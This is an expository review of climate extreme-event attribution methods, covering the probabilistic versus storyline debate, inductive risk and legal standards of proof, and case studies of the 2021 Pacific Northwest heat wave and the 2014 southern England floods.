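*Severe Weather Event Attribution* (Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd, 2019) describes how climate scientists received the proposal. The IPCC's 2014 assessment report noted that a Bayesian approach could reduce uncertainty in some cases but was not yet usual practice. In 2017 Michael Mann, Elisabeth Lloyd and Naomi Oreskes argued for a Bayesian approach in *Climatic Change*, with human influence on the event as an alternative null hypothesis. The journal's editors found the paper so controversial that they commissioned a rebuttal from Peter Stott, David Karoly and Francis Zwiers.

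Stott, Karoly and Zwiers objected that a prior based on global warming in general can be wrong for a particular place. A change in atmospheric circulation may cancel or outweigh the local effect of warmer, moister air. They listed four modelling studies in which circulation and thermodynamics had opposing effects, and warned that a strong prior could mislead researchers about such cases.

Winsberg and colleagues reply that this begs the question. Storyline researchers set circulation aside because they don't trust models to simulate how it will change, and the four counterexamples come from such models. This is a fair objection to treating the four studies as proof. But even if the models are wrong, Stott, Karoly and Zwiers only need it to be plausible that circulation sometimes offsets the effect of warming. If nobody knows how circulation will respond, researchers should use a more uncertain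 prior for the event's overall likelihood rather than assume that the response is zero.

Priors also have a drawback that Trenberth and colleagues mention in passing. When a conventional study starts from "no effect" and finds an effect, the result is further, independent evidence that warming is affecting extremes. Researchers who assume the influence from the start cannot count their result as fresh evidence for it. They can avoid this problem by publishing the strength of the new evidence separately from the prior, so that readers with a different prior can update it themselves.

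### Changing the prior and fixing the circulation

In 2015, Trenberth and colleagues criticized the null hypothesis of no effect for ignoring prior knowledge, and they recommended taking the weather pattern as given. Researchers can adopt either idea without the other, though later writers often treat them as one position. For example, researchers can assign an informed prior to the claim that warming has made heavy rain more frequent in a region, whatever weather pattern produces it. They can also hold a storm's circulation fixed and test the usual null hypothesis that warming did not change the storm's rainfall.

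The word "conditional" adds to the confusion because it is used in two senses. All Bayesian probabilities are conditional on evidence, while a storyline result is conditional on the circulation. Winsberg and colleagues describe Trenberth's 2011 proposal as a "Bayesian conditional approach". They also quote Allen's essay as an objection to the storyline approach, but Allen wrote it in 2011 to defend a null hypothesis, four years before Trenberth and colleagues set out that approach.

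The two proposals also need different justifications. An informed prior is sound if scientists have good reason to expect an effect on this kind of event in this place. Holding the circulation fixed is useful if people want to know about one event, or if models simulate circulation too poorly to estimate its likelihood. Strong evidence of global warming supports using an informed prior much better for heat waves than for storms, and it doesn't show whether holding the circulation fixed is appropriate.

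Lloyd and Shepherd (2023), in *Foundations of attribution in climate-change science*, explain why the second move changes the question. Their example is a set of Prussian army records that counted cavalrymen killed by horse kicks over 20 years. The yearly numbers closely follow the distribution expected of rare chance events, and for the army as a whole there may be nothing more to explain. But each man's commanding officer could probably have named things that might have prevented his death. The statistics of the deaths and the explanation of a single death are both legitimate, and neither can replace the other.

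Probabilistic results describe a class of events, so researchers who find no change in the frequency of that class have not necessarily missed an influence on the event that prompted the study. Some of what storyline researchers call false negatives are correct answers about the class that readers or press officers then apply to the single event, as in NOAA's headline about the Colorado floods.

The US National Academies addressed the same issue in a 2016 report on the attribution of extreme events. According to Winsberg and colleagues, the report stressed that a study's approach and framing can affect its conclusions.

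### Does conditioning reduce false negatives?

If warming does not affect the circulation, conditioning can reduce false negatives without changing the size of the warming effect. In the previous section's model with two normal variables, warming raises the summer temperature by one unit, which is one standard deviation, so a test on a single summer has 17% power, as in Trenberth's illustration. Holding blocking fixed reduces the standard deviation to 0.6, so the same one-unit increase is 1.67 standard deviations and the power rises to 38%.

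The advantage becomes misleading if warming also changes the circulation. Suppose warming still adds one unit to the temperature of a summer with a given amount of blocking, but also makes blocking just rare enough that summers are no hotter on average. An unconditional test then detects a change 5% of the time, as it should, but the conditional test still detects one 38% of the time. Its positive results are correct for summers with the same blocking, but they are false positives if a reader takes them to mean that hot summers have become more common.

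Changes in circulation may have offset the effect of warmer air on the rain that caused the 2013 floods in Germany, when parts of the southeast received a month's rain in three days. In 2016 Friederike Otto, Allen and others used these floods to respond to the proposal to concentrate on thermodynamics. According to García-Portela and Maraun, warmer air alone should have turned a once-in-200-years rainfall into a once-in-120-years one, but the likelihood stayed the same in simulations that also let the circulation change. A researcher who considered only the extra moisture would have reported a large increase in risk.

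A conditional study can also understate the effect. If warming made blocking more common instead of rarer, by the same amount, the full effect on average temperature in the model would be two units, but the conditional estimate would be one. García-Portela and Maraun cite studies in which circulation changes add to the thermodynamic effect. They conclude that fixing the circulation does not necessarily overstate the effect, and note that the critics claimed only that it could and never showed that it generally does.

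Stott and colleagues made a more specific criticism in 2016, arguing that researchers who consider only thermodynamics will always find a role for human influence, even where it is small compared with natural variability. How serious this problem is depends on the study's method. Researchers who reason only that warmer air holds more water have to conclude that warming increased the rain, and they cannot discover that they are wrong. If they simulate the storm with and without the warming, the rain may turn out heavier, lighter or unchanged. Pall and colleagues ran such simulations of the Colorado storm, whereas Trenberth and colleagues did not simulate it.

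Lloyd and Shepherd, who favour the storyline approach, warn that it can produce "just-so stories". If a theory predicts that storm tracks will move towards the poles, and they do, its author tends to regard the shift as explained. But a guess would get the direction right half the time, and about two dozen theories compete to explain this shift. A storyline can be physically plausible and still name the wrong cause. The 5% rule doesn't limit this error because the researchers haven't carried out a statistical test.

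The probabilistic approach can overstate the effect of warming too. García-Portela and Maraun point out that researchers usually reduce an event to one number, which often leaves out the circulation. Stott, Stone and Allen represented the European heat wave of 2003 by the average temperature from June to August, although a persistent blocking high was essential to the event. For the hot, dry summer of 2022, researchers from World Weather Attribution, a group that carries out rapid probabilistic studies, used soil moisture. Warming dries the soil by increasing evaporation, so they found that such dry soil had clearly become more likely. The change in the length of dry spells, which depends more on circulation, is much less certain.

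The results may be right for average temperature or soil moisture. But climate models tend to project fewer summer blocks over Europe, so hot summers could become more common while long heat waves caused by blocks, like that of 2003, become rarer. A reader who applies the result for average temperature to the whole event may overstate the effect of warming. In such cases the probabilistic study resembles a storyline study, because its result mostly reflects thermodynamic change.

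García-Portela and Maraun also object to small sets of models. Researchers usually choose models that reproduce present extremes well, but these models may still simulate the change in extremes incorrectly. If some models show an increase in heavy rain, some a decrease and some neither, a study that happens to use two from the first group will find an increase. World Weather Attribution asks for at least two suitable models, and preferably more. Two are better than one, but they can easily miss part of the range of model results.

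Conditioning also limits how a study can be used. Lloyd and Shepherd acknowledge that a conditional result does not lead directly to a statement about future risk. Even if it is more reliable than an unconditional result, a planner may not be able to use it to estimate how many floods to expect.

### Which mistake costs more

Philosophers call the choice between the two kinds of error a problem of inductive risk. Carl Hempel coined the term for a point that Richard Rudner made in 1953. Evidence is never fully conclusive, so a scientist who accepts or rejects a hypothesis must judge how strong the evidence needs to be, which depends on how bad each mistake would be.

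A short calculation shows how the costs set the standard. Suppose that claiming a false influence does c times as much harm as missing a real one, and let p be the probability that the influence is real. Making the claim risks an expected harm of c(1 − p), while withholding it risks p. Making the claim is the better choice when

p > c / (1 + c)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. In the first row of the table, an event with a negative test result still has a 77% probability of having been affected, so researchers should treat it as affected. If a false claim is four times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold rises to 80% and they should not treat it as affected. An event with a positive result has a 94% probability, which meets the threshold unless a false claim is at least 16 times as harmful. The same evidence can therefore justify different conclusions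 for people with different stakes.

Lloyd and Oreskes (2018) apply this idea to the dispute in *Climate Change Attribution*, arguing that no approach is right or wrong in an absolute sense, because whether society cares more about underestimating or overestimating harm may depend on the context. They were surprised by how strongly, and sometimes personally, most attribution scientists had reacted to the storyline proposal, since it only added a different question.

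Allen argued in 2011 that missing a real effect does no particular harm to climate scientists as a group. One of them might lose a high-profile paper, but that loss is small compared with the damage a false positive would do to their reputation. Lloyd and Oreskes object that this considers the harm to scientists when it should consider the harm to people who fail to prepare for a danger because scientists understated it. They also doubt that scientists' reputations are safe when they fail to warn of important events. Allen does say in the essay that false negatives can do harm, but Lloyd and Oreskes think he does not pursue the point.

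Winsberg and colleagues extend the criticism to Stott, who had warned of "premature attribution", but here it is less fair. In the passage they quote, Stott and colleagues also warn that false attribution could lead to poor decisions about adaptation. A town that spends its money on defences against the wrong hazard is worse off, whatever happens to the scientists' reputations. Stott and colleagues are therefore describing a risk to the public, although they can reasonably be faulted for describing only one of the two risks.

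Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 by proposing that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, according to their own values. Winsberg and colleagues see the probabilistic approach as following Jeffrey's advice, and the storyline approach as making definite claims. The comparison is loose, because storyline studies also report uncertainty, as Pall and colleagues did for Colorado, and probabilistic studies often end with a verdict on whether the change is significant.

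They mainly argue that Jeffrey's advice does not remove values completely. They imagine a forecaster who is confident only that the chance of rain is between 50% and 75%. If she must give one number, she has to decide for her client whether it is worse to get wet or to carry an umbrella for nothing. She can avoid this by giving the whole range. But if she says "at least 60%" instead of "at least 50%", her forecast is more informative and less certain to be right, and clients may differ over which forecast they prefer.

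Winsberg and colleagues conclude that Allen values confidence more and Shepherd values informativeness more, and that neither position is free of values. Some value judgment is therefore unavoidable, but how much depends on how the results are reported. A forecaster who gives both ranges and her confidence in each leaves more of the decision to her clients than one who announces that it will rain. An attribution team can do the same by reporting the size of the effect, its range, and which parts of the weather it held fixed.

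### "More likely than not"

Civil courts have chosen how to weigh the two errors. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) explains that in the US, the UK and nearly all other common-law countries, a claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, which courts generally interpret as a probability above 50%. In the calculation above, this is the right threshold if wrongly holding a defendant liable is as bad as wrongly denying compensation.

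Scientists usually demand much more than "more likely than not". The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. It has used "more likely than not" only in limited circumstances, and its 2010 guidance put the phrase in a note. Lloyd and colleagues want the IPCC to use it routinely, so that judges and policymakers do not mistake a scientific convention for a lack of evidence. They recognize that a lower standard allows more false positives, and do not claim that either false positives or false negatives are worse in general.

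A 2019 assessment of tropical cyclones by Knutson and colleagues shows how much the standard of evidence can matter. When the 11 researchers applied the conventional standard, to avoid false positives, they had low confidence that humans had affected cyclone intensity in any ocean basin. When they tried to reduce false negatives by asking only where the balance of the same evidence lay, ten of the 11 concluded that the strongest cyclones had become more intense worldwide since the early 1980s, and eight concluded that human influence had contributed. These were individual expert judgments, so the share who agreed with a conclusion is not the probability that it is true.

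Lloyd and Shepherd describe a study by Martins and colleagues (2018) of the 2012–2016 drought in northeast Brazil. Observations and a large collection of climate models generally pointed to an increased risk of drought, but two versions of the UK Met Office's model pointed to a decrease. Martins and colleagues reported that they could not find enough evidence of a human influence. Lloyd and Shepherd argue that requiring every line of evidence to agree is an impossibly high standard, and that a standard of "more likely than not" would have allowed a positive statement.

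The claim about this drought may well be right. But if researchers relax the standard or give less weight to certain models only after seeing which results count against attribution, they will produce false positives in other cases. To avoid this, they would need to choose both the standard and the weights before seeing the results.

A court also needs to know whether warming caused the harm, which involves a second threshold that is easy to confuse with the first. In US injury cases, such as lawsuits over asbestos, claimants have established causation by showing that the defendant's conduct at least doubled the risk (a FAR of at least one half). Lloyd and colleagues note that the doubling concerns causation, while "more likely than not" is the standard of proof.

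The evidence that warming made a flood more likely can be strong when the FAR is low, or weaker when it is high. Scientists might be 99% sure that warming made a flood 1.5 times as likely. The FAR is then only one third, so the flood would probably have happened anyway. Or they might think there is a 60% chance that warming tripled the flood's likelihood and a 40% chance that it had no effect. A tripled likelihood gives a FAR of two thirds, so the 60% and the FAR are both above one half. But the overall probability that the flood would not have happened without warming is 0.6 × 2/3, or 40%. A court with a 50% threshold would find for the claimant if it considered the two figures separately, but not if it multiplied them.

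The doubling rule also produces many false negatives or false positives when the PR is close to 2. Suppose 100 towns suffer similar floods and warming has made such floods 1.9 times as likely. About 47 of the floods would not have happened without warming, but no town can meet the test. If the PR is 2.1, all 100 towns can meet it, although about 48 of the floods would have happened anyway. A slightly better climate model could change the result for every town.

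García-Portela and Maraun suggest that storyline studies could use a threshold too. A court might attribute damage to warming only if the added rain or runoff exceeded some multiple of its normal variation, such as two standard deviations, or was enough to overwhelm a particular piece of infrastructure. This would limit claims based on trivial contributions, but it would also bring false negatives back into the storyline approach, since warming can add a real amount of rain that falls short of the threshold.

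Lloyd and colleagues report that attribution studies presented in court typically have confidence levels above 90%, far higher than civil law requires. A lower standard of proof would change little for those studies. It would matter more for droughts and storms, where studies often reach no finding and claimants may have nothing to bring to court.

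## The North American heat wave of June 2021: an event the statistics called impossible

Probabilistic attribution has had most of its success with heat, but the heat wave in western North America in June 2021 was too extreme for the usual statistical methods. Curves fitted to earlier summers gave the temperatures a probability of zero, with or without warming. Researchers have since tried several ways around this problem, and their estimates of how much more likely warming made such heat range from 5 to more than 800 times.

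### A record broken by 4.6 °C

On 29 June 2021 the temperature in Lytton, a village in British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C. According to *The unprecedented Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021* (2023), this broke Canada's previous record by 4.6 °C, and many other places broke theirs by more than 5 °C. The heat came a month before the region is usually hottest, and only about half of its households had air conditioning. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of 619 deaths in British Columbia and almost 300 in Washington and Oregon.

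The heat had several causes. A blocking high, or "heat dome", formed over the region around 25 June. An atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air) arrived from the Pacific at about the same time, and the vapour released heat as it condensed. The air then sank beneath the high and warmed further as it compressed. The midsummer sun was strong, and much of the ground was dry.

Philip and colleagues averaged the daily maximum temperature over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver, and took the highest value of each year. In 2021 that value was 39.7 °C. The previous record, in data going back to 1950, was 34.0 °C.

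### How a fitted curve can rule out a real event

A generalized extreme value distribution has an upper limit, μ − σ/ξ, if its shape parameter ξ is negative, as is common for heat. The best estimate of ξ was negative in all 21 sets of climate model runs that Philip and colleagues used.

Suppose that the hottest day of the year in some region follows a curve with a location of 30 °C, a scale of 2 °C and a shape of −0.25. The limit is then 30 + 2/0.25 = 38 °C. If warming raises the whole curve by 1.2 °C, the limit becomes 39.2 °C. In the upper tail, the PR for reaching a temperature x is about

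PR = [(39.2 − x) / (38 − x)]⁴

as long as x is below 38 °C. The table shows what happens as x approaches the limit and passes it.

| Temperature reached | Return period without warming | Return period with warming | PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 51 years | 14 years | 3.7 |
| 37 °C | 4,100 years | 175 years | 23 |
| 37.9 °C | 41 million years | 1,400 years | 29,000 |
| 38.5 °C | Never | 17,000 years | Infinite |
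| 39.5 °C | Never | Never | None (0/0) |

Warming adds the same 1.2 °C in every row. The PR becomes very large only because the temperature is close to the upper limit of the cooler climate's curve, and it becomes infinite beyond that limit. 39.5 °C is also beyond the warmer climate's limit, so both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined.

The old limit of 38 °C in this example depends on ξ, which is hard to estimate from a few decades of data. It doesn't correspond to any physical threshold. If ξ were −0.2, the old limit would be 40 °C, and the PR for 38.5 °C would be about 19 instead of infinite.

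### Three ways of fitting the outlier

Philip and colleagues ran into this problem when they followed their usual practice of leaving out the event under study. They fitted a curve to temperatures up to 2020 and let its location rise with global temperature. The curve had a shape parameter of about −0.4 and an upper limit of 35.5 °C, give or take 1.3 °C. The 2021 temperature was more than 4 °C above that limit.

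They then left the 2021 value out of the fit but rejected any curve whose limit was below 39.7 °C. The remaining curves fitted the earlier years noticeably worse and put the event's return period at 10,000 years or more. Finally, they included 2021 like any other year, which gave a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower bound of 100 years. They found none of these fits fully satisfactory but based their results on the one that included 2021.

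Including the event risks the selection bias that the usual practice avoids. Philip and colleagues say they chose the exact area for its population and terrain, not its temperatures, although they acknowledge that the heat drew them to the region. Including the event also changes the estimated trend considerably. In the data up to 2020, the hottest day of the year had warmed about twice as fast as the globe, or roughly 2.4 °C for 1.2 °C of global warming. Adding 2021 raises the estimate to 3.1 °C, with a range of 1.2 °C to 4.8 °C.

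The same fit gives a PR of 390, with a 95% range from 3.2 to infinity. For single weather stations in Portland, Seattle and New Westminster (near Vancouver), even the best estimate is infinite, because the temperature recorded at each lies between the limits for the two climates, like the 38.5 °C in the example.

The team then analysed the 21 sets of model runs. Some models are hotter than others, so the team set a separate threshold for each one, the temperature with a return period of 1,000 years in the present climate, instead of using 39.7 °C for all of them. These thresholds ranged from 30 °C to 43 °C. The team then calculated how rare each model's threshold temperature had been before warming. The best estimates of the PR ranged from 1.9 to infinity, and nine of the 21 were infinite. To combine them, the team replaced the infinite values with 10,000. It reported a PR of at least 150,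 without a best estimate, and called such a heat wave "virtually impossible" without human-caused warming.

The choice of 10,000 is arbitrary, but it lowers the combined result. The estimates of added heat required no such choice. They range from 0.2 °C to 2.6 °C across the models, and combining them with the observations gives 2.0 °C (1.2 °C to 2.8 °C).

World Weather Attribution's first report, published soon after the event, described the heat wave as about 2 °C hotter than it would have been at the beginning of the industrial revolution, which sounds like a storyline result for one event. The later paper's abstract is more exact, comparing the event with a 1-in-1,000-year heat wave of the late 19th century, whatever weather pattern produced it.

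### Bad luck or a different kind of heat wave

Philip and colleagues assumed that the event was an extremely unlikely draw from the same distribution as earlier heat waves. To check whether this was plausible, they estimated that the heat had covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so roughly 60 areas of that size could have had such an event. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance every year, a heat wave this rare for its region should occur somewhere in the world about every 15 years. They also considered whether feedbacks, such as those from dry soil, had amplified the heat in a way not seen in earlier heat waves. If so, a curve fitted to those heat waves would not apply to this one.

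Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022), in *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, argue that the event did come from a different distribution. They fitted curves to the records of individual weather stations and found that most of the heat wave's maximum temperatures were above the curves' upper limits. When they included 2021, the curves fitted poorly, with p-values below 0.05, compared with more than 0.2 for the earlier years alone. They conclude that such a fit cannot support any statement about greenhouse gases. In their view, the statistics show only that the temperatures were virtually impossible in any weather experienced before, with or without warming, which is the case in the last row of the table.

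They are right that a poor fit makes the PR of 390 unreliable. But a poor fit doesn't prove that the event belongs to a different distribution, because one very rare value can also spoil the fit of a correct curve. Their criticism of the observations applies less directly to the climate models, which can supply much longer samples. One model, CAM5, provided about 4,000 simulated years of each world and gave a PR of 240, with a range of 150 to 380. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues reply that annual maxima from global models also describe the wrong kind of event. Statisticians have since reduced the problem of the "impossible" result by including the physical drivers of the heat in their curves.

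Bercos-Hickey and colleagues simulated the event itself, using the pseudo-global warming method that Pall and colleagues had applied to the Colorado floods. They ran two regional models ten times each, with and without the estimated warming, and found that the warming had added 0.8 °C to 1 °C to the heat wave. Both models reproduced the blocking high but underestimated the peak temperatures. The team gives no estimate of how warming changed the event's likelihood because it fixed the large-scale weather in the simulations.

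### Rerunning a forecast that had worked

Weather forecasters had predicted the heat wave more than a week ahead. Leach, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts*, therefore used the forecast model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to study the effect of warming. An earlier study had tested the method on a European winter heat wave in 2019. *How weather forecasts can spark a new kind of extreme-event attribution*, a Carbon Brief article by that study's researchers, argues for using models that have already simulated the event successfully, since ordinary climate models often struggle with the most extreme weather.

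Leach and colleagues began with the Centre's forecasts from 3, 7 and 11 days before the peak, and a seasonal forecast from 1 May. Each was an ensemble of 51 runs, except the 11-day forecast, which they expanded to 251. The 3-day forecast contained much of the weather that caused the heat. In the 11-day forecast, the hottest runs only just reached the observed temperature.

They then created a pre-industrial version of each forecast. They reduced carbon dioxide from 420 to 285 parts per million and subtracted the estimated human contribution from the ocean's starting temperatures at all depths and from the sea ice. They estimated that contribution by comparing past observations at each location with an index of human-caused warming. Cooler water is denser, which could have disturbed the currents, so they adjusted its salinity to compensate.

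They also made the opposite changes, raising carbon dioxide to 615 parts per million and warming the ocean, to simulate the event in a future climate. Half the difference between the future and pre-industrial forecasts gives a less noisy estimate of the effect of warming than comparing either one with the present-day forecast. The opposite changes also helped them check that they were not mistaking chaotic differences between forecasts for an effect of warming.

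The team did not change the starting temperatures of the air and land, which therefore had only days or weeks to adjust to the altered ocean. To correct for this, they scaled the results up to match the 1.6 °C of warming that human activity has caused over the world's land. For example, if the land in a pre-industrial forecast had cooled by only 0.4 °C when the heat wave arrived, and the heat wave was 0.3 °C cooler, the scaled effect would be 0.3 × 1.6/0.4 = 1.2 °C. This assumes that the heat wave responds in proportion to land warming, as it did across the team's forecasts. Leach and colleagues warn that this may not hold for events that warming affects by changing circulation.

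To estimate the change in likelihood, they fitted an exponential tail, which has no upper limit, to the hottest fifth of the runs. They then shifted the tail by the estimated warming and compared the probabilities of reaching the 2021 temperature. They chose an exponential tail because the standard extreme value curves fitted several of the ensembles poorly.

Combining all the lead times, they found that human influence had made the heat wave 1.3 °C hotter (0.7 °C to 1.6 °C) and 8 times as likely (2 to 50). The estimates of added heat ranged from 0.7 °C in the 11-day forecast to 1.5 °C in the 3-day one. The seasonal forecast alone gave 1.2 °C and a PR of 5 (2 to 9). The ranges in parentheses cover the middle two thirds of the estimates. The 95% ranges that Philip and colleagues used would be wider.

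A short lead time captures the real event but gives the model little time to adjust, so the scaling has to be larger. If the lead time is long enough to allow more adjustment, the model may no longer produce the event. The seasonal forecast predicted unusually warm conditions over the region, but none of its 51 runs reached the observed temperature. To estimate a probability, the team had to extrapolate from the model's forecasts for earlier summers, so the team's least conditional result also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

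### How much of the heat came from the heat dome

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Increased impact of heat domes on 2021-like heat extremes in North America*, estimated how much of the heat the circulation could explain. They studied a larger area over the hottest week, from 27 June to 3 July, and searched the years 1959 to 2020 for days with similar pressure patterns. After they removed the long-term warming trend, those days were typically 3.7 °C warmer than average, compared with 6.7 °C for the week in 2021. They concluded that the heat dome explained about 55% of the anomaly.

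The other 45% includes everything else that made 2021 hotter than the earlier days, as well as any differences between the pressure patterns. It is not the share due to warming, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the trend. When they matched days by soil moisture instead, they attributed 51% of the anomaly to dry soil. The two shares do not have to add up to 100%, because soil tends to be dry under a heat dome and so they overlap.

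Zhang and colleagues found no clear intensification of heat domes in the observations. In a climate model, the strength of these high-pressure systems had nearly the same distribution in 1991–2020 as before industrialization. Both results support studies that hold the circulation fixed. The same model gives a probability ratio of 807 for a week as hot as that of 2021.

The importance of dry soil is less clear. Leach and colleagues left the land surface unchanged partly because another study had found that soil moisture played only a minor role in this heat wave. If soil moisture played a larger role and warming had helped to dry the soil, their estimates are too low.

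### How one heat wave can have a PR of 150 and a PR of 8

Thompson and colleagues compare the studies and list how much global warming each removed. The table adds the seasonal forecast, which is the closest to an unconditional result.

| Analysis | What researchers held fixed | Global warming removed | Added heat | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip and colleagues | Nothing about the weather pattern | 1.2 °C | 2.0 °C | At least 150 |
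| Leach and colleagues, all lead times | The atmosphere 3 days to 2 months ahead | 1.25 °C | 1.3 °C | 8 |
| Leach and colleagues, seasonal forecast | The atmosphere on 1 May | 1.25 °C | 1.2 °C | 5 |
| Bercos-Hickey and colleagues | The large-scale weather during the event | 0.8 °C | 0.8 °C to 1 °C | No estimate |

The baseline explains why Bercos-Hickey and colleagues found less added heat than Leach and colleagues. Both found about 1 °C or slightly more per degree of global warming. But the baseline can't explain the gap between 150 and 8, because Philip and Leach removed almost the same amount of warming. They also used the same area and measure of temperature.

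Conditioning changes the meaning of the PR. The PR of 150 compares how often such heat occurs in any year, while the PR of 8 is based partly on forecasts that started from the weather of late June 2021. But conditioning doesn't explain why the second PR is so much lower. The PR tended to fall as Leach and colleagues used longer lead times, which condition less on the weather of that month. Their seasonal estimate is the most comparable with the 150, and at 5 it is even lower than the 8.

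Incomplete adjustment is a better explanation. Thompson and colleagues note that the forecast and regional models may not have fully adapted to the cooler climate, which would make the estimated effect of warming too small. Leach and colleagues corrected for slow adjustment, but their scaling cannot add feedbacks the model never simulated, such as those from soil that warming had already dried.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the two teams' assumptions about the tail. With an exponential tail, adding d degrees multiplies the probability by e^(d/β), where β measures how slowly the tail thins out. If 1.3 °C gives a PR of 8, then β is about 0.63 °C, and the larger estimate of added heat, 2.0 °C, would give a PR of about 25, still well below 150. The curves that Philip and colleagues fitted to the models have upper limits, and near a limit the PR can grow far more quickly.

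The earlier example shows how sensitive such a curve is. For an event with a return period of 1,000 years in the warmer climate, the PR is about 1,700 if warming added 1.2 °C, about 130 if it added 1.0 °C, and 27 if it added 0.8 °C. A difference of 0.4 °C therefore changes the PR by a factor of more than 60, and 0.4 °C is less than half the width of the range around either team's combined estimate.

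### Which figures to rely on

The estimates of added heat are the most robust. Researchers using very different methods put it at roughly 1 °C to 2 °C. Philip's and Bercos-Hickey's ranges do not overlap, but Leach's overlaps with both, and Bercos-Hickey and colleagues removed less global warming. The 1,000-year return period and the exact PRs are much less certain because they depend on the shape of an unobserved tail.

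The difference between the PRs hardly matters for meeting the FAR of one half that some courts require. A PR of 150 gives a FAR of 0.99 and a PR of 8 gives 0.88, although the lower end of Leach and colleagues' range only just reaches one half. The difference matters much more to planners. Philip and colleagues estimate that if global warming reaches 2 °C, 0.8 °C more than in 2021, a 1-in-1,000-year event will occur every 5 to 10 years. Leach and colleagues estimate that the probability is doubling every 20 years, with a range of 10 to 50. If the extra 0.8 °C took 40 years, the event would become about four times as likely, but would still occur only about once every 250 years.

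As with the Russian heat wave, the role of warming looks different when judged by the event's size than by its probability. The temperature was 7 °C above that of a typical year's hottest day, and Leach and colleagues attribute 1.3 °C of this, less than a fifth, to warming. They caution that the last fifth of the heat may cause much more than a fifth of the harm. *Forecast attribution reveals enhanced heat mortality from climate change in British Columbia* (2025) extends the forecast-based method from temperatures to deaths.

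## British and European rainstorms, 2014 to 2024: when the circulation may itself be changing

Storyline researchers assume that the weather pattern would have occurred even without warming. This assumption was fairly safe for the 2021 heat dome, because Zhang and colleagues had found no clear change in such systems. It is less safe for rainstorms in northwest Europe, which depend on the jet stream, a band of strong westerly winds high above the Atlantic. If warming has made stormy patterns more common, researchers who hold the pattern fixed leave out part of warming's effect.

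### The southern England floods of January 2014

In the winter of 2013/14 the jet stream reached unusually far east and steered one storm after another into southern England. Oxford's Radcliffe Observatory, which has measured rain since 1767, had its wettest January. The rain was exceptional for its persistence. The highest 30-day flow of the Thames was the second highest since 1883, though its highest daily flow was not unusual and no five-day rainfall total that winter set a record. Insured losses came to £451 million.

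In *Human influence on climate in the 2014 southern England winter floods*, Schaller, Kay and colleagues (2016) estimated how human influence had changed both the moisture and the circulation. They ran 134,354 simulations of the winter on weather@home, the volunteer computing project that had supplied the large ensemble for the Russian heat wave. Of the simulations, 17,367 used the greenhouse gases, sea temperatures and sea ice of 2013/14, and the rest used a pre-industrial atmosphere and a cooler sea.

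The team measured circulation by the average January pressure at a point northwest of Scotland, where low pressure goes with heavy rain in southern England. It also counted the days with a "zonal" pattern, in which the winds blow straight from the west and the jet stream extends towards Europe. January 2014 had 26 such days, the most in any January since 1871. To estimate the effects on flooding, the team fed the simulated rain and temperature into a model of the Thames and combined the results with flood maps.

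| Event in the present climate | Best estimate of the change due to human influence | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1-in-100-year low pressure northwest of Scotland | 55% more likely | No change to over 120% more likely |
| 24 zonal days in January | 34% more likely | 8% less to 104% more likely |
| 1-in-100-year January rain in southern England | 43% more likely | No change to 164% more likely |
| 1-in-100-year 30-day flow of the Thames | 21% more likely | 12% less to 133% more likely |
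| 1-in-100-year daily flow of the Thames | 4% more likely | 17% less to 30% more likely |
| Properties at risk in a flood of about this rarity | 1,000 more | 4,000 fewer to 8,000 more |

Schaller and colleagues attributed about two thirds of the increased risk of heavy rain to thermodynamic changes and one third to circulation. To separate the two, they reweighted the simulations without human influence so that their pressures northwest of Scotland matched those in the present-day runs.

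Suppose, using invented numbers, that very low pressure occurs in 10% of Januaries without human influence and 12% with it. Without human influence, the rain passes the threshold in 5% of low-pressure Januaries and 0.22% of the others, or 0.70% of all Januaries. To estimate the effect of the changed circulation alone, the researchers count each low-pressure run as 1.2 runs and each of the others as slightly less than one. This raises the probability of heavy rain from 0.70% to 0.79%. If the present-day probability is 1%, the remaining increase comes from other changes, mainly moister air, and circulation accounts for about a third of the total increase. The overall PR is 1.43, as in the real study, but a comparison with the circulation held fixed would give only 1.26.

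The split between thermodynamic and circulation effects is approximate, because the pressure at one point is a crude summary of the winds over an ocean. Any circulation change that doesn't show up in that pressure counts as thermodynamic. Observations can't settle the split either. Neither the pressure nor the rainfall has a statistically significant trend in more than a century of records, but Schaller and colleagues note that their test for a change in extreme rain had little power.

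### Eleven versions of a cooler sea

Most of the uncertainty in these results comes from not knowing exactly how warm the Atlantic would have been in 2014 without human influence. Schaller and colleagues took 11 estimates of the human-caused warming from different climate models and subtracted each one from the observed sea temperatures, which gave them 11 counterfactual worlds. Chance adds much less uncertainty. About 174 of the 17,367 present-day runs pass a 1-in-100-year threshold, and random variation would typically change that count by only about 8%.

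The pattern of warming matters because storms in the middle latitudes draw their energy from the temperature difference between north and south. If human influence warmed the Atlantic more in the south than in the north, it increased that difference, and removing that influence weakens the storms. Across the 11 estimates, the increase in extreme rain correlated about equally with the change in this difference (0.74) and with the amount of global warming (0.73).

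The risk of extreme rain changed least with the warming pattern from a model called HadGEM2-ES, where the jet stream was about as strong without human influence as with it. The risk changed most with the pattern from another model, CCSM4, where the strong jet stream disappeared from the counterfactual world without human influence.

Flood risk can rise or fall depending on the warming pattern chosen. The rain becomes no less likely under any of the patterns, but the ranges for river flow and for properties at risk extend below zero. One reason is that the worst floods on the lower Thames have often come from heavy rain on melting snow, as in March 1947, and snow has become less common. If a warming pattern adds little rain, the loss of snowmelt floods may outweigh the effect of that rain. The river also floods after four to seven days of heavy rain on saturated ground, but the simulated increase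 in rain was smaller over five days than over 30.

At the average insurance claim of about £24,000, the extra properties at risk add about £24 million in potential losses, with a range from a £96 million decrease to a £192 million increase. This range is incomplete because all the simulations came from one atmospheric model. However, Schaller and colleagues deliberately kept warming patterns that fitted the observed trends in the North Atlantic poorly, and excluding those might have narrowed the range.

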